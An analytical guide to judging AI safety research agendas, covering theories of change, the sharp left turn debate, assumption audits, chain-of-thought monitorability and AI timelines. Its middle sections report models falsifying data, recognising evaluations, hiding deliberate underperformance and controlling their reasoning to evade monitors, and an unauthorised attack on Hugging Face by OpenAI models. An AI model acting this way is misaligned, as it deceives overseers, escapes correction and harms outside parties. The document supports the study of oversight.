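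Yudkowsky advises against ever reasoning this way, which seems too strong, because a funder who estimates only the total can't see which link is weak or what evidence would change the answer. It is safer to keep the chain to four or five links and also estimate the total directly. If the two answers differ widely, at least one of them is wrong. The estimate should also include alternative routes. For example, if there is a 0.2 chance that a government would require the detector when developers don't adopt it voluntarily, the chance of adoption rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

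### Placing an agenda with the risk equation

The last link in the chain, from adoption to lower risk, is the hardest to estimate. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrow a formula from other safety-critical industries that helps to break it down:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The hazard is a source of danger, including how severe and common it is. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The owners of a chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (reducing the hazard), build far from towns (reducing exposure) and give workers protective clothing (reducing vulnerability).

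Each calculation covers one hazard, and evaluators can add up the results for several hazards, weighting each by the hazard's probability. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional" and use the multiplication sign only to show that the factors interact. They divide safety research into four areas according to which factors the research reduces. The examples in the table are agendas or methods that fit their descriptions of these areas.

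| Area | Main factor reduced | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: withstanding attacks and unusual situations | Vulnerability | Making a model resist jailbreaks |
| Monitoring: identifying hazards | Exposure | Lie detectors |
| Alignment: making the model itself less hazardous | Hazard | Inoculation prompting |
| Systemic safety: reducing dangers from the surrounding institutions and society | All three | Helping decision-makers reason better about AI |

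Placing an agenda this way shows what else has to happen for it to reduce risk. A lie detector, for example, reduces exposure only if somebody keeps a flagged model away from anything it could damage. A working alignment method would depend less on such precautions, because the model would be less dangerous wherever people used it.

Factors can also interact in ways that cancel a benefit. Suppose a detector halves the chance that a deceptive model gets into any particular company's network. If developers trust the detector so much that they connect models to twice as many networks, the expected number of networks that deceptive models get into is unchanged. An evaluator should therefore ask how people will change their behavior once they feel safer.

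Some methods reduce risk by several routes. Hendrycks and Mazeika's example is anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour. It can reveal new ways for a system to fail, reduce an operator's exposure to them and trigger a fail-safe that limits the damage. For such an agenda, it is best to estimate only the benefit from the main route, because adding up all three may count the same benefit three times.

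Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer version that divides by people's ability to cope with or recover from an accident. They note that this ability might be zero if people lost control of a powerful AI, which would make the risk infinite. This explains why such accidents differ from ordinary ones, but it doesn't help rank agendas, because every agenda aimed at that scenario would score infinity.

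### Do dangerous-capability evaluations change decisions?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do something harmful, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. They are a good case for examining adoption because testing a model does not by itself make it safer. Under the if-then commitments in companies' safety frameworks, a model that reaches a capability threshold in testing should get stronger safeguards or stay unreleased.

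There is some evidence that developers act on test results when they release models. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The safeguards were applied because the tests had failed to show that the models were safe, even though they had not shown that the models were dangerous. Even an imprecise test can therefore affect a decision. Funding a more precise test might lead a developer to leave the safeguards off, because the test might indicate that the model is safe. That saves money and inconvenience if the test is right, but increases the risk if it is wrong.

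The companies still released the models, so these cases are evidence that evaluations can lead to safeguards, but not that a bad result would stop a release. To illustrate why this could matter, suppose that an evaluation agenda has a 0.8 chance of causing developers to add safeguards that cut risk by 0.2 points, and a 0.05 chance of stopping a release that would have added 4 points. The expected reduction in risk is 0.16 points from the safeguards and 0.2 from the stopped release. The 2025 cases support a high value for the first probability but provide little evidence about the second, on which more than half of the total reduction depends.

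It is also unclear how much credit the tests deserve. Companies might have added the safeguards anyway, because competitors were doing so or because they feared bad publicity. An evaluator can look for evidence in system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards. The case that a test led to a safeguard is stronger if the card ties that safeguard to a particular result and if the company published the threshold before running the test. An evaluator can also compare successive versions of the safety framework, since a test has no effect if the company raises the threshold just as its models approach it.

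Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some practices legal requirements. Such laws would make the adoption of evaluation research depend less on developers' goodwill.

Adopting an evaluation could even do harm. Models increasingly recognise tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that they also exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A developer that bases its release decisions on evaluations will release a dangerous model if they miss the danger.

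### Does the agenda address the hard part?

Even a method that works and that every developer adopts might leave most of the risk in place. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticized most of the field on these grounds in 2022. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system becomes highly capable in many new areas at once but its alignment fails to carry over.

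Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but much of humanity's later ability came from culture and textbooks rather than genes. Humans also went on to invent birth control. Soares expects AI systems to make many of their gains similarly, outside the training process that developers use to correct them. If so, developers would have no easy way to correct the goals of the newly capable system.

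Soares goes through a series of plans and asks whether each would help with this problem if it succeeded. One proposal is to train AI to be truthful, so that developers can ask whether it is plotting against them. Soares objects that nobody knows how to keep a system pursuing a chosen goal through the jump, even one much simpler than truth, such as making as much diamond as possible.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an attempt to train a second system, a reporter, that reveals what the main AI knows. Soares thinks the reporter may stop understanding the AI just as the AI starts to form unfamiliar concepts. If the reporter keeps up by becoming far more capable, developers have to align it as well.

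He views interpretability more favorably and thinks it deserves more effort. But he thinks it would solve the hard problem only under three conditions, all of which he doubts: the tools still work on difficult concepts after the jump, the AI's design happens to make it easy to aim, and people understand it well enough to aim it.

The agenda Soares treats most favourably is John Wentworth's search for concepts that many different minds would share. He does not expect it to succeed, but he approves of it because success would solve a large part of the problem. An evaluator can use this test without sharing his pessimism, by assuming that everything earlier in the chain has gone perfectly and asking how much risk remains.

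Soares counts at least nine approaches that assume the problem away or try to avoid it, and two others that might add a little safety if somebody else solves it. He thinks about three approaches that MIRI supports, and one or two from elsewhere, address part of it directly. But he says that MIRI funds, or offers to fund, nearly everyone whose original work he thinks would help, so MIRI's support doesn't independently confirm his judgement. He also wrote most of the opposing arguments himself, as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warns that he has probably misunderstood some of them.

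#### The replies

Several researchers replied to his post. Paul Christiano, who worked on ELK, thought the sharp left turn was too vague to guide research. His group writes down specific ways an AI might gain abilities far beyond its training, then looks for cases where a proposed alignment method would fail to keep up. For example, the AI might search for good strategies internally, or reason about how to think better. Christiano saw real problems in some of these cases but none that looked fatal. He added that an AI that was aligned up to that point would try to stay aligned as it improved its own thinking.

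Wentworth objected that turning a vague danger into a precise problem may be the hard part, in which case researchers who work only on clear problems will miss it. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant having examples that show how particular approaches fail, not being mathematically formal. He thought the sharp left turn did not yet have any such examples. Wentworth largely accepted this.

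Rohin Shah agreed that his plans did not address the sharp left turn. He thought it unlikely and was trying to solve alignment in the situations he expected. Richard Ngo thought Soares's view had perhaps a 20% chance of being right, and agreed that more people should prepare for cases where alignment is hard. One of the researchers behind the truthfulness proposal said it had never been a complete plan for alignment. They had expected work on truthful AI to face many of the same difficulties as alignment and benefit from many of the same solutions.

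Quintin Pope criticized the analogy between AI training and evolution. Evolution shaped how people learn and what they find rewarding, but did not directly choose their goals. Pope thinks AI training is better compared to how one person's values develop from their rewards and experiences. There are billions of examples of this and only one of human evolution, and the results look less alarming. For example, a person who grew up loving dogs would probably not wipe out dogs after becoming vastly more powerful.

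These replies weaken the claim that a sharp left turn is the default outcome, but they don't rule it out. Soares also says that his view does not predict much more advance evidence than people already have, so reassuring results from present models would not change his mind much. This makes the view hard to test, and evaluators will have to choose a probability for it. (Whether results from today's models carry over to a new kind of AI is a broader question with its own evidence.)

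Ngo's 20% chance of a sharp left turn could reduce the lie detector's value by more than a fifth. If the detector would be useless after a sharp left turn but would work as planned otherwise, its value falls from 0.09 points to 0.072, assuming that it would remove a full point of risk whenever there is no such turn. But there may be little risk to remove in that case. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 60% with a sharp left turn and 5% without one. The total risk is then 16% (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5%), and 12 of those 16 points come from the scenario that Ngo considers unlikely. Agendas that ignore the sharp left turn can together remove at most the other 4 points.

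The 60% and 5% are invented, and someone who sees more danger in gradual progress would get a different answer. But the calculation shows that someone can think Soares is probably wrong and still want a large share of the field to work on his problem.

### Indirect routes to lower risk

Soares wants to know how research would bear on one particular failure. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is simplistic to demand that all work reduce risk so directly. Older methods of safety analysis start from an accident and trace a chain of events back to a "root cause". Accidents in complex systems often have many causes that reinforce each other, including some that never appear in such a chain.

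Hendrycks and Mazeika list many of these diffuse causes. They consider safety culture, meaning the attitudes of the people who build a system, especially important. Cost also matters, because designers include more safety features when the features are cheap. Operators who get too many false alarms learn to ignore warnings. Competition leads teams to cut corners, and a safety team may have too few staff or too little computing power to do its job. Research can affect several of these causes without fixing any particular failure. For instance, a good benchmark can give a whole field a clear problem to work on, and early work can get safety features into a technology before its design becomes hard to change. The early internet lacked such features, and they say it remains much less secure as a result.

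This is a fair objection to a chain with only one route from result to lower risk. A funder who accepted only direct effects would reject work that made a known safeguard ten times cheaper, even though that work might prevent more harm than a new safeguard nobody could afford. But if funders accept indirect effects, researchers can claim that almost any project improves safety culture, because even a paper that did nothing else would have raised awareness.

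Researchers can fix this by writing out the chain for the indirect effect too. A team that promises cheaper safeguards can say what the safeguards cost now, which developers have rejected them because of the cost, and how many would use them at the lower price. Cultural effects are harder to measure, but they should still lead to visible changes, such as a developer giving its safety team more computing power or letting it delay a release. If the researchers can't name a change that an outsider could observe, the evaluator has little reason to credit the agenda with a cultural effect.

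Indirect work also depends on what other people produce. Soares makes this point about political cooperation between AI companies, which he supports. An agreement not to race would give researchers more time, but they would still have to find a technical solution, and the companies' leaders would have to recognise a good one. Similarly, a careful safety culture is worth more when effective safeguards exist. An evaluator who credits an agenda with improving culture or reducing competition should therefore name the safeguards or research that would benefit, and check that somebody is working on them.

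## Checking what kind of AI the agenda assumes

Every link in a theory of change depends on what the AI is like. For example, a lie-detecting probe works only if the network represents honesty in a form the probe can find. Researchers rarely notice such assumptions in their own experiments because they choose models on which their methods can run, but the methods may fail if developers later build a different kind of AI. An evaluator therefore needs to know which AI paradigm, or broad way of building AI, an agenda assumes. Most current agendas assume a large language model that developers train further with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results.

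### An assumption audit

An audit starts with a list of what the agenda needs to be true, under five headings.

| Heading | What to ask | An agenda that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How does the system turn inputs into outputs? | Probes, which need readable internal activity |
| Training | Where do its abilities and goals come from? | Inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts |
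| Form of reasoning | Does it think in text or inside the network? | Chain-of-thought monitoring |
| Access | Who can inspect or change the model? | Outside audits that need the model's internals |
| Smoothness | Will the next systems resemble the last ones? | Any method that relies on fixing failures as they appear |

The evaluator then marks the assumptions that the agenda would fail without. A simple way to find them is to suppose that one assumption is false and everything else goes well, and ask whether the final product would still be useful. Sometimes it would be, and would only cost more.

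The evaluator next estimates how likely each marked assumption is to hold for the systems that matter, and must first decide which systems those are. Some researchers think that current methods need to last only until AI can take over safety research from people. The first AI that can do so may look a lot like today's models. John Wentworth thinks this horizon is too short. He expects new paradigms before superintelligence, and says people must understand what carries over between them, or they won't recognise when an AI assistant's safety research is plausible but wrong. Two evaluators who agree about every technical fact could still give the same agenda very different chances if one is considering the first AIs that can take over safety research and the other is considering their distant successors.

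The last step is to look for a transfer test, in which researchers try a method, unchanged, on a system that breaks one of its assumptions. The lie-detection probe that worked across three model families passed a mild test of this kind, since all three were language models. A harder test could use the research models that Davies and Bearman (2026) point to in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which reason in continuous internal states, some without any text. A team whose method depends on text could find out now how much of it still works on such a model.

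### Post-training, assumption by assumption

Post-training is a good agenda to practise on because Arb Research has already written out the agenda's assumptions. The table covers most of them, and its last column gives an illustrative judgement about whether the agenda would fail if the assumption were false.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Essential? |
|---|---|---|
| Language models might scale to AGI | The methods suit systems that no longer matter | Yes |
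| Progress is generally smooth | Dangerous failures arrive before developers have practised on mild ones | Yes |
| No hidden optimiser forms inside the model | The model may have goals that its training never touched | Only if the model can hide them |
| Deception is hard without practice | The model may behave well just to get through training | Only if it has something to hide |
| The model learns roughly human concepts | Rewards for "honesty" teach something that merely resembles it | Yes |
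| Alignment is a superficial feature | A light retraining is not enough | No, but costs rise |
| Thoughts are translucent (marked "maybe") | Trainers lose one way of noticing trouble | No |

Two of these assumptions are that the model has no hidden goals and that it cannot deceive its trainers, and the agenda needs only one of them to be true. A model without hidden goals has little reason to deceive its trainers, and a model that cannot deceive them will reveal its goals, which gives the trainers a chance to correct them. If each assumption independently has a 0.7 chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is 0.91. An evaluator who treats every assumption on the list as essential would instead multiply the two probabilities, get 0.49, and be far too pessimistic.

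The two may not be independent, though, and test results don't settle either of them. In one of Apollo Research's simulated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 17 of 10,000. Better post-training may not explain the drop, because across Apollo's tests Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, includes both the results and this caveat.

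Even a published list of assumptions needs checking against the particular method. Arb Research lists the same assumptions for steering, but omits that steering also needs access to the model's internal activity. A company has this access to its own model, but a customer who reaches the model only through the company's servers usually doesn't.

### Does the architecture matter at all?

In 2022, Cameron Berg proposed five questions for any safety agenda to answer in order. What learning architecture will advanced AI use? What bad outcomes does that architecture make likely? How could people prevent them? How would they put the prevention into practice? How soon will the AI arrive? Each answer depends on the one before it, so a wrong guess about architecture could make all the later answers wrong. Some researchers think it is a mistake to start from architecture, as Berg does.

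Wentworth replied that the first question was unnecessary and might do harm. He sees misalignment as a general property of strong optimisation, so he considers the details of any one architecture mostly irrelevant and wants a theory that resembles thermodynamics. He also said that machine learning moves to a new architecture roughly every five years, which would make work tied to the old one obsolete.

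Berg answered that two AI systems that learned by different methods might both come to seek power, yet need different remedies. He compared this to training dogs. Some rules apply to every breed, but Afghan hounds are apparently much harder to train than golden retrievers, and the general rules may not be enough for them. Wentworth guessed that Afghan hounds just need more of the same training. He also thought the burden of proof lay with Berg, who had called the questions necessary. Berg replied that he had only called them probably necessary, and that he meant something much broader by "architecture" than Wentworth supposed.

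Another participant worried about the fixed order, because a researcher who always starts from one architecture may never notice when the same failure turns up in many. Such a pattern is a strong clue about the failure's cause.

Berg seems right about remedies. A general theory of agents might show what conditions an aligned system must meet, but somebody would still have to make a real network meet them, just as an engineer needs more than thermodynamics to decide how thick to make a particular boiler. Wentworth's point is stronger as a warning about how long results last, although his five-year figure looks doubtful. The transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, dates from 2017, and the most discussed design change of 2026 is a variant of it.

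Developers did change how they trained models to reason. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. This made a new safety agenda possible without a new architecture.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Few agendas depend more on the kind of AI they assume than chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring. According to the Stanford AI Lab, researchers first demonstrated it in November 2023, on the written "thoughts" of an agent called AutoGPT, and then hardly anyone pursued it for more than a year. The lab suspects that the idea needed models like o1. A meta-analysis published six days after OpenAI announced o1 showed that writing out reasoning had mostly helped earlier models only with mathematics, logic and coding, so there had seemed to be little in the text worth monitoring. The term "CoT monitoring"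 appeared in a paper in March 2025, and companies were using the technique in their products about a year later.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought works. First, a transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out in one pass, so for a hard problem it has to write down intermediate steps and read them back in. Second, models have been bad at keeping information out of their chain of thought, even when instructed to.

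Either reason could stop holding. *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (July 2025) calls the opportunity fragile in its title. It has 41 authors at several laboratories and institutes, including, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* also describes written reasoning as an incomplete record of what a model computes, and lists four ways to lose that record: the text drifts away from legible English, training puts direct pressure on it, training for something else affects it indirectly, or reasoning moves inside the network. In January 2026, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* added commercial pressure to these technical threats, a warning about the Frontier Model Forum's own members, since the forum is an industry body.

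#### Five conditions

Davies and Bearman break the agenda's requirements into a chain of five conditions. The last column summarises evidence from 2026, mostly from OpenAI's tests of Astra.

| Condition | How it can fail | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes down its reasoning, and needs to | Reasoning moves inside the network | Weaker: Astra can do much more without writing |
| People can read the text | It drifts into a private shorthand | Mixed: Google DeepMind still finds its newest model's text legible |
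| The text reflects the real reasoning | Invented justifications, filler or hidden codes | Weaker in some tests, but no sign of hidden codes |
| A monitor catches the harm | The monitor is too weak, or colludes with the model | Weaker when testers tell Astra to evade it |
| Reading the text adds to watching actions | Action monitors catch up, or the text becomes uninformative | Still true on average, by a smaller margin |

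The third condition is the hardest to check, since a text can be readable and still misleading. To catch invented justifications, researchers put a hint in the question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it. They can also alter the written steps. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on those steps. To find hidden codes, they reword the text without changing its apparent meaning. A drop in performance suggests that the exact wording carried information. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers reports a full set of these tests.

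#### The measurements of 2026

OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability. The main cause is that Astra writes less. Its chains of thought are shorter than Sol's, more of them are empty or nearly empty, and they often leave out the evidence that a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared chains of the same length, much of the difference in monitorability disappeared at the longer lengths, except in a few tests. In one set of health questions, for example, something OpenAI had added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of the addition.

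Astra can write less of its reasoning because it can do more without writing. The UK AI Security Institute gave models mathematics problems to answer with no written reasoning, and expressed the difficulty they could handle as a length of time. Sol reached 3.6 minutes and Astra reached 30.9. This matters for the first of Korbak's two reasons, because harmful plans that once needed written steps may no longer need them.

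The second reason has also weakened. OpenAI measures "controllability", which is how often a model follows an instruction about its own reasoning, such as writing it in lowercase or avoiding certain words. On reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model that can control how its reasoning looks could make it look innocent. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, monitors usually missed it. In one test, information that a monitor was reading its reasoning was enough to make Astra write less.

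Monitoring worked better on hard tasks. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while working on another task. The model needed thousands of tokens of reasoning to solve these problems, and a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. It also stresses that most of the bad results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

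Other companies' results are less stark. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly better at controlling its reasoning than an earlier preview. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, but found it no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for length. Astra may therefore be an extreme case, though all three developers now report some difficulty.

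#### Was it the architecture?

Just before the release, reports that Astra used a "looped transformer" alarmed many safety researchers. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* that an ordinary reasoning model writes out a step and feeds the text back through the whole network. A looped one also sends information repeatedly through the same block of layers, and nobody can read what passes between the loops. Studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so developers have a strong reason to use them.

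OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, and Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability, which grew during reinforcement learning. That assurance doesn't cover Astra's greater ability to work without writing, which OpenAI found was correlated with controllability.

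An evaluator who listed only one threat, "developers switch to an unreadable architecture", would have missed most of this. Astra still writes its reasoning in text, but that text became less useful even though the paradigm, broadly described, stayed the same. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried more about the precedent than about Astra, because competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

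#### Access

All of this assumes that the monitor can see the reasoning. *Beyond Training: A Feasibility Taxonomy for Inference-Time AI Governance* (2026) reports, based on vendors' documentation as of May 2026, that OpenAI gave its customers only summaries, while Anthropic could return the reasoning itself, though some of its models left it out by default. One reason for companies to withhold the reasoning is that rivals could train their own models on it.

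Lack of access to a model's reasoning can limit even professional evaluators. Apollo Research could see Astra's reasoning for two days but never Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's rate of recognising tests with that of the older GPT-5.5. An agenda to improve a company's internal monitoring can ignore this problem, but one meant to equip regulators or independent auditors should specify the access it needs and who has agreed to provide it.

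#### What the agenda is worth now

Models' written reasoning has already proved useful. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation, and investigators relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. OpenAI says its monitoring, which was not running, would probably have caught the activity.

For future systems, it is more useful to ask what share of dangerous behaviour still needs written reasoning than whether monitoring "works". To use invented figures, a monitor that catches 90% of the behaviour that needs written reasoning and 20% of the rest would catch 55% overall if half of the behaviour needed it, but 34% if only a fifth did. The jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes suggests that this share is falling.

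Projects within the agenda depend on this share to different degrees. A better monitor loses value as the share falls, while a better measure of monitorability may gain value because developers could use it to tell when to stop relying on the text. Other projects try to make the assumption true, for example by finding training methods that keep reasoning readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for the same purpose. Developers partly choose the form of AI reasoning, so an evaluator should ask what they would give up by choosing differently. So far, disclosure alone hasn't been enough. As Davies and Bearman note, OpenAI reported the decline and released the model anyway. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it does not specify the limit in its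 report on Astra.

### Smooth or sudden progress

The rise in controllability was smoother than it looks in percentage points. Controllability rose by 14 points between the first two models and by 45 between the next two, but the odds (successes per failure) rose about 11-fold and then about 8-fold. Someone who had assumed after Sol that the odds would rise 11-fold again would have predicted about 68% for Astra, not far above the actual 60.9%, though two points make a weak trend.

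"Progress is smooth" is too vague for an audit, because a quantity can grow steadily and still pass, between one release and the next, the point at which a safety method stops working. An evaluator should ask for the quantity the agenda depends on, its recent values, and the value at which the method would fail. For chain-of-thought monitoring, a good candidate is the length of task that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. That length rose almost ninefold from Sol to Astra, and another rise of that size would take it to more than four hours.

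Agendas also differ in how they depend on smooth progress. Post-training depends on mild failures appearing before dangerous ones, on having enough time to fix them, and on the fixes still working on the next model. A sudden jump of the kind Soares expects would remove all three. Control research depends less on smooth progress because it assumes from the start that the model is misaligned, but its tests still have to cover what the model can do. A proof that held for agents of any ability would not depend on smooth progress at all, which is one attraction of theory.

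### Bets on another kind of AI

Some researchers accept the risk that developers will never build the kind of AI their agenda assumes. The clearest example in Arb Research's survey is brain-like AGI safety. Its researchers expect advanced AI to use a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. The system would plan with an internal model of the world and learn to judge how good its plans are. They think the human brain works in a similar way, and that certain circuits in it help produce social and moral instincts. If they can learn how those circuits turn rewards and experience into human values, developers might be able to build something similar into an AI.

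If language models remain the route to advanced AI, there may be nowhere to put such a circuit, because a language model gets much of its behaviour from human text before any reinforcement learning. How rewards shape values would still matter, since developers use reinforcement learning on language models too, but the agenda would have to compete with research that addresses this question directly on the models people use.

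"Scientist AI" depends on people adopting a different kind of AI: powerful systems that model the world and report their uncertainty, but don't pursue goals of their own. Such a system could speed up science without the dangers of an agent. But companies already sell language models as agents, and a safe alternative does little good if customers prefer the dangerous version. The agenda's fallback is to use a non-agentic system to check the actions an agent proposes and block the unsafe ones. This would be useful even if most AI systems were language-model agents, as long as the checker's model of the world was accurate enough to judge their actions. An evaluator might reasonably give the fallback more weight than the original aim.

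Other researchers try to avoid assuming any particular AI design. Those who work on "high-actuation spaces" point out that interpretability tools are designed for AI that runs as linear algebra on graphics chips, so probes and steering might not transfer to, say, chips modelled on nerve cells. These researchers propose to describe a system's goals in a mathematical form that doesn't depend on what the system runs on. Researchers in agent foundations aim to do something similar for agency and optimisation.

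This work can still be correct if language models remain the route to advanced AI, but it loses its main advantage over narrower research, which is that it would survive a change of paradigm. It also still has to be connected to real networks. We can't apply a theorem about all agents with consistent goals to a language model until someone shows that the model has consistent goals, or comes close enough. The claim that the work applies to any substrate is therefore an assumption, and it belongs in the audit with the others.

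### Fast feedback or durable results

Narrow assumptions let researchers learn quickly. A team that studies written reasoning can test an idea on current models and drop it if it fails. The Astra results were bad news for the agenda, but they came within about fourteen months of the 2025 warning and showed which conditions had weakened. Nobody could test a theory of all possible minds as clearly in that time. But narrow assumptions also mean that a new model can undo years of work.

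The choice between a narrow and a broad agenda depends heavily on which kind of AI is likely. Suppose a narrow agenda has a 0.3 chance of success if language models remain the route to advanced AI and no chance otherwise, while a broad agenda has a 0.1 chance either way. If success is worth the same in both cases, the narrow agenda is better whenever the chance that language models remain the route is above one in three. The 0.3 rests on experiments, but the 0.1 is mostly a guess because broad agendas produce few results that could correct it.

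Researchers can reduce the disadvantages on both sides. Theorists can derive predictions that tests on current models could disprove. For example, Wentworth's supporters could check whether separately trained systems share translatable concepts. A team that monitors written reasoning can decide in advance when to switch to another signal, such as the model's internal activity. It might switch once models can do an hour's worth of mathematics without writing out their reasoning, which Astra is already about halfway to doing.

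## Fitting the agenda to uncertain timelines

A team can study the right kind of AI and still finish too late. Whether it finishes in time depends on the timeline and the lead time, both of which are uncertain. The timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a given level of capability. The lead time is the time from the start of the research until the result is in use where it matters, including the months or years a developer needs to test a method and build it into its own systems.

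### The chance of delivering in time

An evaluator doesn't have to guess a single arrival date. It is better to list several, multiply the probability of each by the chance that the work is finished and in use by then, and add the products:

P(in time) = Σ p(t) × F(t)

Here p(t) is the probability that the AI arrives in year t, and F(t) is the probability that developers are using the result by then. The figures below are illustrative.

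| AI arrives in | Probability | Chance the work is in use by then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 |
| 4 years | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| 8 years | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.320 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.545 |

Now suppose new evidence changes the three probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The total falls to 0.41 (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.16). The agenda has lost a quarter of its chance although nothing about the research has changed. A slow agenda loses more and a quick one hardly loses anything:

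| Agenda | Chance of being in use within 2, 4 and 8 years | Longer timeline | Shorter timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.5, 0.6, 0.65 | 0.595 | 0.56 |
| Medium | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.545 | 0.41 |
| Slow | 0, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.315 | 0.17 |

The completion chances already account for the chance that the research never works, so none of them reaches 1. An evaluator who uses this total in a theory of change shouldn't also multiply it by the chance that the method works.

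The completion chances should also depend on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in two years, that will probably be because AI was already doing much of the research, and some of that help would have gone to safety teams. Raising the two-year completion chance from 0.2 to 0.3 for this reason would increase the medium agenda's total on the shorter timeline from 0.41 to 0.46.

Someone who can't choose between two timelines can average the results. With equal weight on the two timelines above, the medium agenda averages about 0.48.

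### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the shortest AI timelines. In the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

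These forecasts have changed a lot. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an easier milestone, was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, they moved their dates much earlier.

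The main reason was a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

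The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

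AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is also disputed. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Accounting for this extra computing power brings AI's share below half. This matters for timelines because a company can't keep increasing its computing power as easily as it can copy an AI researcher.

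Other forecasters have drawn on the same report. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards shorter timelines and moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI keeps accelerating until it is superintelligent. If several people shortened their timelines in November 2026, an evaluator should therefore not treat their forecasts as independent evidence. An older estimate from METR's Thomas Kwa shows how much models can differ. His simple eight-parameter model, published in February before most of this evidence existed, predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

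#### The jump in pretraining loss

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different kind of evidence, the company's record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

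If AI research has permanently sped up, the early dates deserve much more weight. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), argues instead in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so the gains from two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power came all at once. If so, the steep fall should end when OpenAI has used up the backlog, so the next few models will be a useful test of this explanation.

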